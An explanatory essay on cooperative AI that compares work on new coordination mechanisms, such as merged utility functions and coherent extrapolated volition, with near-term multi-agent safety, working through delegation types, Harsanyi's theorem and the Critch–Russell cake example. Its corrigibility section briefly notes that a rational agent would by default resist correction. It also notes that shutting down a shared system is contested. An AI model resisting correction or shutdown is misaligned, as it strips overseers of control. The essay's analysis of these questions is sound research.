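# New AI coordination mechanisms or present multi-agent safety: which research should come first?

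## Existing and new ways for AI systems to cooperate

A coordination mechanism is a way for parties with different aims to settle on a joint course of action and keep to it. Examples include contracts, elections, companies and courts. AI systems increasingly take part in these mechanisms on behalf of people or organisations, which the literature calls their principals. An AI agent may buy goods for one person, or reply to a supplier's agent on behalf of a firm. Some researchers study the harm that such agents can do when they interact. Others study whether AI could give people new forms of cooperation. The two groups compete for much the same funding and talent.

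Both subjects fall within cooperative AI, a field that Allan Dafoe and colleagues named and outlined in 2020. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, they described problems of cooperation as those "in which agents seek ways to jointly improve their welfare", from driving on a highway to keeping the peace between states. They wanted researchers to build machines that can cooperate and tools that help mixed populations of people and machines cooperate. This agenda is so broad that it leaves open what to work on first.

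### Christiano's default, and what might go beyond it

On 27 June 2021, a user called Quinn asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, which opinions on "multi-multi delegation" deserved scrutiny. The term means many people handing work to many AI systems. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied with a sketch that is still a good overview of the subject.

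Christiano expected AI systems to begin with tools similar to those people already use to cooperate, such as contracts, joint ownership of companies and voting. One person's AI may sign a contract with another person's AI, and a voter may have an AI delegate that casts the vote or advises on it. Groups can also use an AI through their ordinary procedures. For example, a company can appoint an AI chief executive overseen by its board, or a government agency can use an AI to enforce regulations under its officials' supervision. These arrangements can nest. A company with AI shareholders might deploy an AI that signs contracts with other companies' AIs, while further AIs enforce those contracts under a process the contracts define.

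He called this the default and said he was mostly interested in where it falls short or is impractical. AI might also support new forms of cooperation, and he described two kinds.

One is novel oversight, in which the AI answers to something other than an existing decision-making body. Christiano gave two examples. The first was a merged utility function, a single objective that combines those of several principals and that one agent pursues. The second was collective idealisation, which means acting on what a group would want if its members knew more and had reflected longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is the best-known version of this. In the default arrangement, a board that oversees an AI chief executive keeps arguing and voting, and can reverse its decisions the next quarter. With a merged utility function, the principals instead agree once on how to combine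 their objectives and build that agreement into the agent's objective.

The other kind depends on cheap AI labour. Some schemes are possible today but take too much time or money to be worthwhile. AI systems could write many more contracts and negotiate them quickly, and citizens could vote directly on far more of the state's decisions. Principals could also cut agency costs, the losses that arise when those doing the work have different aims from those who ordered it. Christiano suggested overseeing fewer decisions more carefully, for instance by auditing a few exhaustively instead of glancing at all of them.

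A commenter in the thread called these two kinds of cooperation "prosaic" and "nonprosaic", and considered both important. Prosaic cooperation relies on an existing mechanism, such as a contract, vote, firm or court, which people now run with AI or hand over to it. Nonprosaic cooperation needs a new mechanism that only AI makes possible or practical.

The boundary between existing and new ways to cooperate is clear for merged utility functions, since two people cannot become one decision-maker with a single fixed objective. It is much less clear for cheap labour. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, an April 2026 article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several current designs. In its scheme for automated negotiation, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates talk through a neutral mediating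 system, which can receive private information without passing it on and searches for deals that every party would approve of. Each delegate then brings its party a proposal and an explanation of the trade-offs.

The article's arbitration scheme is similar. The parties agree in advance to send disputes to an AI adjudicator and confirm its reading of their contract. If a dispute arises, the adjudicator collects documents and transaction logs, interviews both sides, simulates a debate on points where reasonable views differ, and issues a reasoned judgment, which an escrow account can carry out automatically. A party that objects can pay for a deeper review, then for human auditors, and as a last resort go to court.

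Each step here has a human counterpart, and only the lower price is new. Forethought expects that cheap, trusted arbitration would make possible agreements that people now avoid because a dispute would cost too much. In April 2026, it judged that language models could already do basic versions of most of these steps, but that no system could yet offer the neutrality the full scheme requires or sort out conflicting digital evidence about physical events. It also warned that confidential coordination tools would work as well for price-fixing and coup plots as for honest bargains. Still, a developer can try such a tool on low-stakes disputes and improve it gradually, so this kind of mechanism has a more obvious starting point than a merged utility function.

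### Four kinds of delegation

Quinn's phrase "multi-multi" comes from the scheme that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) uses to organise twenty-nine research directions relevant to human survival. Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. To delegate well, people need to understand what a system will do, convey what they want from it, and keep or regain control when understanding and instruction fail. Critch and Krueger preferred "delegation" to "alignment" because it extends more naturally to groups. It is fairly clear what it means for one AI to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means for an AI to be aligned with several people who disagree.

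Their four types count the principals first and the AI systems second.

In the **single/single** case, one principal delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive, Alice, delegating to an employee, Bob. Alice needs to have some understanding of what Bob can do, explain what she wants in a way he will understand, and be able to revoke his building access if he starts to behave erratically. The principal may be an institution if it is organised well enough for the AI to treat it as one person.

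**Single/multi.** One principal runs several AI systems, as when a company deploys a fleet of them for a common purpose. Even with one principal, the systems can fail to coordinate and waste energy or pollute. They are also harder to control, because shutting them all down at once may be unsafe even if shutting down any one of them is safe. Similarly, a hospital could not cope if all its doctors took the same day off sick.

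In the **multi/single** case, several principals share one AI system. Competing companies or governments might jointly control a powerful system that incorporates all their beliefs and values. Critch and Krueger hoped that making control easier to share would reduce the pressure to race to use such a system first. One safeguard they mention is letting any member of a diverse governing committee start a shutdown.

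In the **multi/multi** case, several principals each rely on AI systems that deal with one another. Quinn's later post *Master plan spec* (2022) gives a commercial example in which the boards of two corporations negotiate a merger and leave most of the work to automated assistants. Critch and Krueger cite a real precedent, the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms.

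Having several principals raises a social choice problem about whose wishes count and how much. If there are also several AI systems, there is a strategic problem, because each system's best action may depend on what the others do. A merged utility function would remove the strategic problem by turning a multi/multi situation into a multi/single one, leaving only the social choice problem to solve.

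Critch and Krueger also argue that single/single delegation is unlikely to last for any powerful system, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and rival laboratories have strong reasons to reproduce the system's abilities. Progress on single/single delegation can therefore do harm if it leads companies to release many capable systems before anyone understands how those systems will interact.

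### The basic terms, in one table

Suppose companies A and B share a computing cluster, and each has an AI agent that schedules its jobs. Each agent can restrain itself to a fair share of the capacity or grab all it can get. If both grab, the cluster slows down for everyone. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B's agent restrains | B's agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
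| **A's agent grabs** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The numbers come from each company's *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Each company's agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. For company A, an even chance of 4 or 1 has an expected utility of 2.5, so its agent would prefer a certain 3.

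An outcome, or the policy that leads to it, is *Pareto-optimal* if no change can make one party better off without making another worse off. Three of the four cells are Pareto-optimal, including the two lopsided ones, so a Pareto-optimal outcome can be unfair. The cell where both agents grab is not Pareto-optimal, because both companies would prefer 3 to 2.

An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both agents to grab. If B's agent restrains, A's agent gets 4 by grabbing and 3 by restraining; if B's agent grabs, A's agent gets 2 by grabbing and 1 by restraining. Grabbing is better either way, and the same holds for B's agent. This outcome is the only one that is not Pareto-optimal. The example is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, although all would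 be better off if all cooperated. The dilemma arises even though both agents serve their principals faithfully.

The same table shows how the mechanisms differ. A contract, which is an existing mechanism, changes the payoffs. If an enforceable agreement fines an agent's company more than 1 for grabbing, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other side does, and both companies get 3. But if drafting and enforcement cost each company 1.5, each is left with 1.5, which is less than the 2 it had without a contract, so they won't make one. If AI labour brings the cost down to 0.1, each keeps 2.9 and the contract is worth having, which illustrates Christiano's point about cheap labour.

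A merged utility function would remove the game between the two companies, because a single agent would schedule both companies' jobs and maximise, say, the sum of their utilities. The totals in the four cells are then 6, 5, 5 and 4, so the agent picks mutual restraint. The utilities could be combined in other ways, and Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell have proved that the calculation changes when the principals hold different beliefs about the world.

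Software can also cooperate in a way that people cannot. Critch and Krueger describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Suppose each company submits the program "restrain if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise grab". Both programs then restrain, and each company gets 3. A company that switches to any other program faces an opponent that grabs, and gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. This makes mutual restraint an equilibrium without a court to enforce it or a merger of aims.

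An AI is *corrigible* if it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down. Critch and Krueger use a definition from Nate Soares and colleagues, in which such a system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Corrigibility is harder to define for an AI with several principals. If company A halts the merged scheduler because it dislikes the results, A may consider this a correction, but company B may consider it a breach of the bargain.

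### What a claim about priority asserts

To say that one line of research should come first is to say more than that it is worthwhile. Such claims usually rest on three factors, which can be multiplied to estimate what one more researcher would achieve:

value of one more researcher = (value of solving 1% more of the problem) × (percentage solved per 1% more effort) × (percentage rise in effort from one more researcher)

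*Importance*, the first factor, depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how much of it the research could avert. The importance of new coordination mechanisms depends largely on whether Christiano's default would be good enough, which he left open. *Tractability*, the second factor, is how much progress a given amount of effort produces. A theorist working on merged utility functions needs results that would hold for systems people might really build, while someone studying failures among present agents needs to reproduce a failure and test a remedy.

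The third factor is *neglectedness*. One recruit adds 10% to a field of ten people and 0.1% to a field of a thousand, so with the other factors equal, the recruit achieves a hundred times as much in the smaller field. In 2020 Critch and Krueger observed that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had concentrated on single/single delegation, and Quinn said much the same two years later in *Master plan spec*. Neither counted the work, and both wrote before AI agents were widely used. Even if their observation still holds, it doesn't show whether new mechanisms or present failures are more neglected, because both lie largely outside single/single delegation.

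The value of research also depends on *timing*. Research is worth less if better-informed people, or better AI systems, could soon do it with far less effort. It is worth more if its results will be needed before then, which is the core of Christiano's case for starting early. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which states signed in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, as a sign that institutions can react in time. They also cite the flash crash as a warning that interacting algorithms may act too fast for institutions to respond. They conclude that technical thinking about multi/multi delegation should begin before the world needs the answers, but they expressly decline to rank their twenty-nine research directions.

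Each direction comes with a discussion of its possible side effects, which any ranking must also take into account. Backfire risk, the chance that research meant to reduce a harm will increase it, can turn a large estimate of value into a negative one.

The dispute is over whether researchers should work first on new coordination mechanisms, including merged utility functions and collective idealisation, or on near-term multi-agent safety, which deals with harms from interactions among AI agents that exist now or will exist soon. The argument for working on new mechanisms now is that usable designs should be ready before powerful AI systems need them.

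## Merged utility functions: definition, theorems and limits

Of the new mechanisms Christiano sketched, the merged utility function has the most mathematics behind it, so it is a good case for checking progress toward a usable design. The idea is more than a decade older than his sketch.

### Merging compared with trade

In *trade or merge?*, a July post to the SL4 mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) began with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade under a contract, but then they must bargain over terms and enforce them, and they will miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. They can also merge, which removes some of these costs but raises agency costs, since someone must monitor the managers of the larger company.

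Dai defined merging two AIs as creating a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The transfer matters as much as the shared objective because it leaves the original AIs with no resources they could use to cheat. Under a contract, each side keeps its own aims and resources, so it may later find it profitable to cheat.

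Dai thought merging would suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because the agency costs would not have to be ongoing. The original AIs would check once, while building the new one, that it will pursue the agreed objective. Dai considered this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one remained, a "singleton" pursuing a weighted average of everyone's goals. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves might each adopt the combined utility function instead. They would need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done so, and Dai noted that when only two blocs are left, no third party remains.

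All of this depends on inspectors checking the new AI when it is built, which they can do if its objective is an explicit function that they can read. Whether present AI models have utility functions at all is a separate question. Dai also assumed that the joint objective should be a weighted average. The argument for that form comes from welfare economics.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a planner who chooses on behalf of a group. The options are lotteries, meaning that each leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that every member of the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the planner does too, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the members are. It follows that the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, give or take a constant:

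U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

These conditions alone allow negative weights, which would make the planner count someone's happiness as a loss. A stronger condition rules this out by requiring the planner to prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. *Measure of Morality* (2025) includes a condition of this kind, called strong Pareto, in its formal statement of the theorem.

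Economists have examined the result closely for seventy years. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which led later authors to offer various new proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion is fairly robust, since a planner who violates the Pareto conditions only slightly still ends up close to a weighted sum. This matters for building such a system because no real system would meet the conditions exactly.

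The theorem implies that if principals who want to share an agent have the same beliefs about the world, every Pareto-optimal policy for the agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. Two principals then need to negotiate only one number, the weight of the first relative to the second.

That number has no definite meaning until the parties also agree on a scale. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change its owner's choices, but it does change the sum. In the computing-cluster example, the merged scheduler picked mutual restraint. If company A states its utilities on a scale ten times larger, mutual restraint scores 33, but letting A grab and making B hold back scores 41, so the scheduler favours A. The researcher Johannes Treutlein pointed out in a forum comment that simply summing utilities is underspecified until someone chooses the scaling.

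Harsanyi's other important assumption is that everyone accepts the same probabilities for each lottery. But two governments considering a joint AI system might disagree about how the climate will respond to a policy, or whether a third country is arming. As *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts, the economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem does not hold when people have different beliefs.

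### Weights that follow the evidence

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what replaces the fixed sum for an agent that makes a series of decisions and learns as it goes. They describe each principal by a utility function and a model of the world, which gives probabilities for how the agent's actions will change the world and what the agent will observe. The principals may have different utility functions and models, but they must agree on one policy before the agent starts.

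Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent has to do two things. It must judge how good an action is for each principal by that principal's own beliefs. And as observations come in, it must shift each principal's weight in proportion to how well that principal's beliefs predicted them. For principals Alice and Bob, the agent gives each possible action this score and takes the action with the highest:

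score = (Alice's starting weight × the probability Alice's beliefs gave to the observations so far × Alice's expected utility) + (the same product for Bob)

The proof relies on the agent being able to toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies. This means the pairs of expected utilities it can reach form a convex region, one without dents. Any point on the region's outer edge maximises some weighted sum of the two expectations. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on that edge, so it maximises a fixed weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each computed at the outset from that principal's own beliefs.

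A single decision-maker might believe that a hidden coin toss has already settled whether Alice's model of the world is true and only her utility counts, or Bob's model is true and only his does. If the coin's odds equal the starting weights, this decision-maker maximises the same sum. After each observation, the decision-maker would update the odds by Bayes' rule, multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what happened. When Alice and Bob share beliefs, the two multipliers are always equal, so the relative weights don't change and Harsanyi's formula follows as a special case.

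The use of each principal's own beliefs is unsurprising, but the shift in weights is stranger, since the agent comes to give more weight to the interests of whoever made the better predictions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier single-author version, explains the shift as the settling of bets. People who disagree about the future can both expect to gain from a bet. If the agent could still shift its priorities in a way that amounts to a bet both principals would accept, its policy is not yet Pareto-optimal.

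### The cake example

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. It can give the whole cake to either of them or give each of them half. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares about the colour. Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green, and Bob's probabilities are the reverse. The robot sees the colour before it acts, but Alice and Bob must choose its policy beforehand. The table gives each person's expected utility according to their own beliefs.

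| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
| Bob gets the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Split in half | 20 | 20 |
| Fair coin toss for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| Alice gets it if red, Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

The 27 for the colour bet is 90% of 30. Both prefer the bet to an equal split, although one of them will get no cake.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Once the robot has seen the cake, whatever its colour, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20*r* + 20(1 − *r*), which equals 20. Giving everything to Alice therefore scores highest only if *r* is above 2/3, and giving everything to Bob scores highest only if *r* is below 1/3. The bet requires the robot to give everything to Alice if the cake is red and everything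 to Bob if it is green, but no single *r* is both above 2/3 and below 1/3.

The only exceptions are ties. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. Even then, Alice can expect at most 20. At 2/3, Bob can likewise expect at most 20.

Suppose instead that the robot follows Critch and Russell's rule and starts with equal weights of 0.5. The cake turns out to be red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9, so her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Bob had given it 0.1, so his becomes 0.05. Rescaled to add to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so the robot gives her the whole cake, which scores 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets the whole cake.

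The starting weights don't have to be equal, since any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 (roughly 0.18 to 0.82) produces the same bet. The size of the disagreement matters more. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, less than the split. The rule would correctly have the robot cut the cake in half, because equal starting weights would move only to 0.6 and 0.4.

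### A small test, and the loser's view of it

Desai, Critch and Russell implemented the rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (NeurIPS 2018). Their agent moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. The first principal wants it to reach one goal and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach a different goal and believes that the ice makes a move fail 20% of the time, sending the agent to a neighbouring square.

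The researchers first ran the agent in a world where moves never fail. It set off towards the second principal's goal, but each successful move multiplied the ratio of the second principal's weight to the first's by 0.8. After eight moves the ratio had fallen to about 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards the first principal's goal. When they ran the same policy on slippery ice, the first move failed. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so that principal's weight dropped to zero, and no later evidence could have restored it.

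Desai and colleagues then considered each run from the loser's point of view. At every step of the first run, they simulated how much the second principal, who still believed the ice was slippery, would expect to receive from then on. This expectation stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The researchers recognised that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Dai's definition prevents this by having the principals hand over everything they own, which an AI might do but a government would not. Critch and Russell left for future work the case in which principals keep some control after the system is running.

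The experiment is weak evidence that the idea can be built, because the programmers wrote both world-models and both goals into the agent by hand. One conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) objected that it involved no reinforcement learning, only planning with known models. Another called the work "conceptually genius" but thought its assumptions made it much less practical, since people often turn down an efficient deal in favour of a fairer one.

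### Should the agent honour a bet at all?

Some economists would reject the cake bet even though Alice and Bob both want it. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes cannot be wrong, but that trade based on incompatible beliefs is questionable because at least one party may be mistaken. They propose counting one option as an improvement on another only if everyone prefers it and there is a single set of beliefs that, if everyone held it, could justify all those preferences.

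The cake bet fails this standard. Alice prefers the bet to a split only if she thinks the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if he thinks it is below 1/3, so no shared belief would make the bet attractive to both. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues more generally that when people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons, their agreement should not bind society.

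If one accepts this, Harsanyi's weights can stay fixed. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that if the Pareto condition applies only to choices on which people hold identical beliefs, society can use a weighted sum of everyone's utilities and a weighted sum of everyone's probabilities. A robot built this way would start by assigning red and green equal probability, keep its weights fixed, and cut the cake in half.

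Which repair is better depends on whom the agent serves. Principals who are free to leave will compare 27 with 20, and Critch worried that they would build separate systems and race if a shared one were not attractive enough. But when an agent acts for a whole population, most of those people never agreed to any bet, and it seems hard to justify citizens losing influence over policy because they misjudged an economic forecast. The shifting rule therefore looks more suitable for treaties and joint ventures than for government.

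### Who sets the starting weights

The theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy, including those that serve one principal and ignore the other, but it doesn't show how to choose among them. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights by adding axioms to Harsanyi's, but the principals would first have to accept those axioms, and a stronger principal would have little reason to do so.

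A natural minimum requirement is that a deal leaves nobody worse off than no deal would. Suppose that without the robot, Alice and Bob would split the cake, for 20 each. A starting weight of 0.85 for Alice makes the robot give her the whole cake if it is red and split it if it is green. Alice then expects 29 and Bob expects 18. The policy is Pareto-optimal, but Bob will refuse it because he would get 20 without it. Critch listed six problems, in ascending order of difficulty, that a satisfactory theory of negotiation has to solve, and put this one first.

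Threats make it harder. If Alice convinces Bob that she will throw the cake away unless he accepts 0.85, his alternative falls from 20 to nothing, and 18 becomes worth having. Formally, his position is the same as if he had never had a claim to the cake. Most people would call this extortion and distinguish it from hard bargaining, in which Alice merely has a better offer elsewhere. A theory that formally distinguishes the two needs a baseline for what each side would have done if it weren't trying to influence the other, and there is no agreed way to set one. Merging may even make matters worse, because if the weights reflect what each side could destroy, a party that expects to merge has a reason to acquire weapons beforehand.

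### Whether the principals report honestly

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have stopped changing their minds in response, an assumption they call critical. It fails if, for example, Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not. She would then want to learn from him, and Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. Open problems include how such a trade should work and how a machine could learn people's utilities and beliefs, since hardly anyone can write them down.

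Principals can also gain by lying about their beliefs, although one of the conference reviewers thought that the shifting weights would remove this incentive, since a principal gains influence by describing reality well. In the cake example, suppose that Bob still believes in green at 90% but tells the robot that he considers the colours equally likely. If the cake is green, he has still predicted it better than Alice and gets all of it. If it is red, Alice's weight rises only to 0.64, just under 2/3, so the robot splits the cake. By his true beliefs, Bob now expects 29 instead of 27, while Alice expects only 18. Alice can do the same to him. The next table gives Alice's expectation first and Bob's second, with equal starting weights.

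| | Bob reports honestly | Bob claims 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports honestly** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice claims 50/50** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

If these are the only two reports available, each of them does better by lying whatever the other does, and they end up with an equal split that both like less than the bet they would get by both being honest. Merging was meant to remove this kind of social dilemma, but they now compete over what to tell the merged agent instead of over actions. Critch listed the problem as "incentive compatibility" and pointed to the large economic literature on designing rules that reward honesty. Two AIs that could inspect each other's workings might avoid the problem, but human principals cannot inspect each other this way.

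### Flat frontiers and the limits of rational merging

Even when principals are honest and agree on what is fair, there may be no weight that ensures a fair outcome. In the cake example, a whole cake is worth 30 and half is worth more than 15, so splitting it is optimal for a wide range of weights. Suppose instead that each principal values cake in proportion to its size, so that half is worth exactly 15. The frontier (the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes) is then a straight line from "all to Alice" to "all to Bob". If Alice's weight is even slightly above 0.5, she gets everything. At exactly 0.5, every division scores the same, so the robot has no reason to prefer an equal one.

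Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves and the weights determine a single point. The principals lose almost nothing from this change. Participants in online discussions of merging have instead proposed a lottery over weights. The principals bargain over a probability distribution, draw one set of weights from it, and build an agent that uses those weights permanently. If the draw is fair between an agent that favours Alice and one that favours Bob, Alice and Bob each expect 15. The principals must lose the power to back out before they learn who has lost the draw, so this remedy depends heavily on enforcement.

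Dai had found the same difficulty two months after proposing mergers, and drew a more radical conclusion. In Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if, for instance, they fight a ruinous war or take half each.

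Suppose two rational AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, consider merging into an AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. The merged AI would pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less promising goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge. It would agree only if its own goal had close to a 50% chance of being pursued, so the merged AI would have to prefer an even gamble between paperclips and staples to getting either one for certain. Standard decision theory counts that preference as irrational, because a gamble's expected utility cannot exceed the utility of its best outcome.

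In another example, the two AIs have the same tastes but different beliefs. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each try costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% confident in its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ. On its own, each AI would try its guess, expecting 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 45%, expect 1.35 from a try, and leave the safe alone, so the original AIs would again refuse to merge.

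Later work removes much of the difficulty in both examples. If the paperclip and staple AIs hold a lottery before merging, each gets its even chance, and the resulting AI is an ordinary maximiser of one goal. In the safe example, Critch and Russell's rule avoids averaging the AIs' beliefs. If the contents go to whichever AI guessed right, the merged agent values each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it. It values both guesses at 2.7 and tries both.

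Dai's underlying point still holds in a narrower form. The lottery and the maximiser it produces, viewed as a single agent, still prefer a gamble to either of its outcomes. Critch and Russell's agent counts as Bayesian only because their proof uses an imaginary coin, which ties how the world works to whose interests matter. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction and that many would regard mixing facts and values as a basic error. A merged agent can act as if it had one set of beliefs and one utility function, but its designers have to keep the principals' separate beliefs inside it.

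### Work in 2025 and 2026

Critch and Russell remarked that their theorem needs only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra, and took this as a sign that more easy results remained to be found. Few people in machine learning seem to have looked for them. The 2018 grid-world paper is still the most direct extension, and there has been little progress on most of Critch's six problems.

Economists are actively studying this subject. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people who consider a range of probabilities plausible instead of committing to one. Earlier work had found that, for such people, a planner who respects unanimous preferences can give everyone a positive weight as long as at least one probability distribution is plausible to all of them. Principals who are unsure of their beliefs can therefore sometimes share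 an agent with fixed weights where confident principals could not.

Kurata and Nakamura find that if the planner must also respect cases in which everyone declines to say that one option is at least as good as another, the result is in most cases a dictatorship. The planner follows one person's tastes and ignores the rest. In their example, a reform gives Ann a utility of 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both 0. Both think that the probability of the first state is between 20% and 80%. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good, because the reform has an expected utility of +10 for Ann if the probability is 80%, and for Bob if it is 20%. The planner must then also decline to say so, even though the reform's average utility is −20 in either state. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences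 under uncertainty?* (2025) likewise found the ordinary Pareto principle harder to satisfy than earlier results had suggested.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) deals with people whose preferences are incomplete even when the probabilities are known. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) derives conditions under which society's beliefs combine those of its members. This literature is mostly about planners and public policy, and someone would have to adapt it to agents that act and learn over time.

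In the closest current work in AI, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Lee, Kondor and Ngo ask when several agents can form a larger one that leaves every member better off. They represent an agent by the probabilities it assigns to possible outcomes and treat the logarithm of each probability as the agent's utility for that outcome, which mirrors how developers train language models. The composite agent's probabilities are a weighted geometric average of the members'.

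Lee and colleagues prove that with only two possible outcomes, two agents with different probabilities can never both gain. The average always falls between their probabilities, so at least one agent's favoured outcome becomes less likely. With three or more outcomes, some groups can merge so that everyone gains, but for some sets of agents no positive weights achieve this. If the composite takes an ordinary average instead, no member can gain without another losing. The model describes parts of a single neural network more naturally than it describes two companies, and it doesn't address threats or false reports. Ngo also supervises projects on how agents merge with and threaten one another at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, so some new researchers are entering the area. They would inherit a sound theorem for honest principals who have already agreed on their weights,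 but very little on how to secure that honesty and agreement.

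## Collective idealisation: definition and the parts that can be tried now

Collective idealisation, Christiano's other example of novel oversight, would have the AI act on what its principals would want after reflection. A merged utility function instead takes each principal's objective as it stands. If Alice's stated objective is one she would abandon after a month's thought, the merged agent will pursue it anyway. Collective idealisation has no theorem like Critch and Russell's to support it, but several groups have tried some of its parts on real people.

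### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the first goal to give a superintelligent AI. He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred decides to take box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want after certain changes to their knowledge and character.

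Yudkowsky lists four changes. If people "knew more", they would stop making choices based on factual errors, as Fred does. If they "thought faster", they would notice better plans and arguments that they now miss. The third change is to make people more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The fourth change is that people would have "grown up farther together", so the AI has to predict how they would influence one another as well as what each would conclude alone.

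In principle, the AI would model each person's mind in detail, add knowledge to the model, let the modelled mind think for a year or mature for fifty years, and see what it then wanted. Yudkowsky expected only an approximation of this. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition, without being able to tell how any one person would vote.

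How far to trust an extrapolation depends on three quantities. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone might go either way on a major decision about what kind of person to become. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. They would readily accept a short-distance extrapolation after hearing the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

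"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and that no strong disagreement counters them. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity can cancel a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody can now understand. That may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

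Before he published the essay, Yudkowsky began to fear that if every change needed so much agreement, people could never replace a poor initial design. He demoted these rules to features that a later system might adopt, so the original text never quite settles how much agreement counts as coherence.

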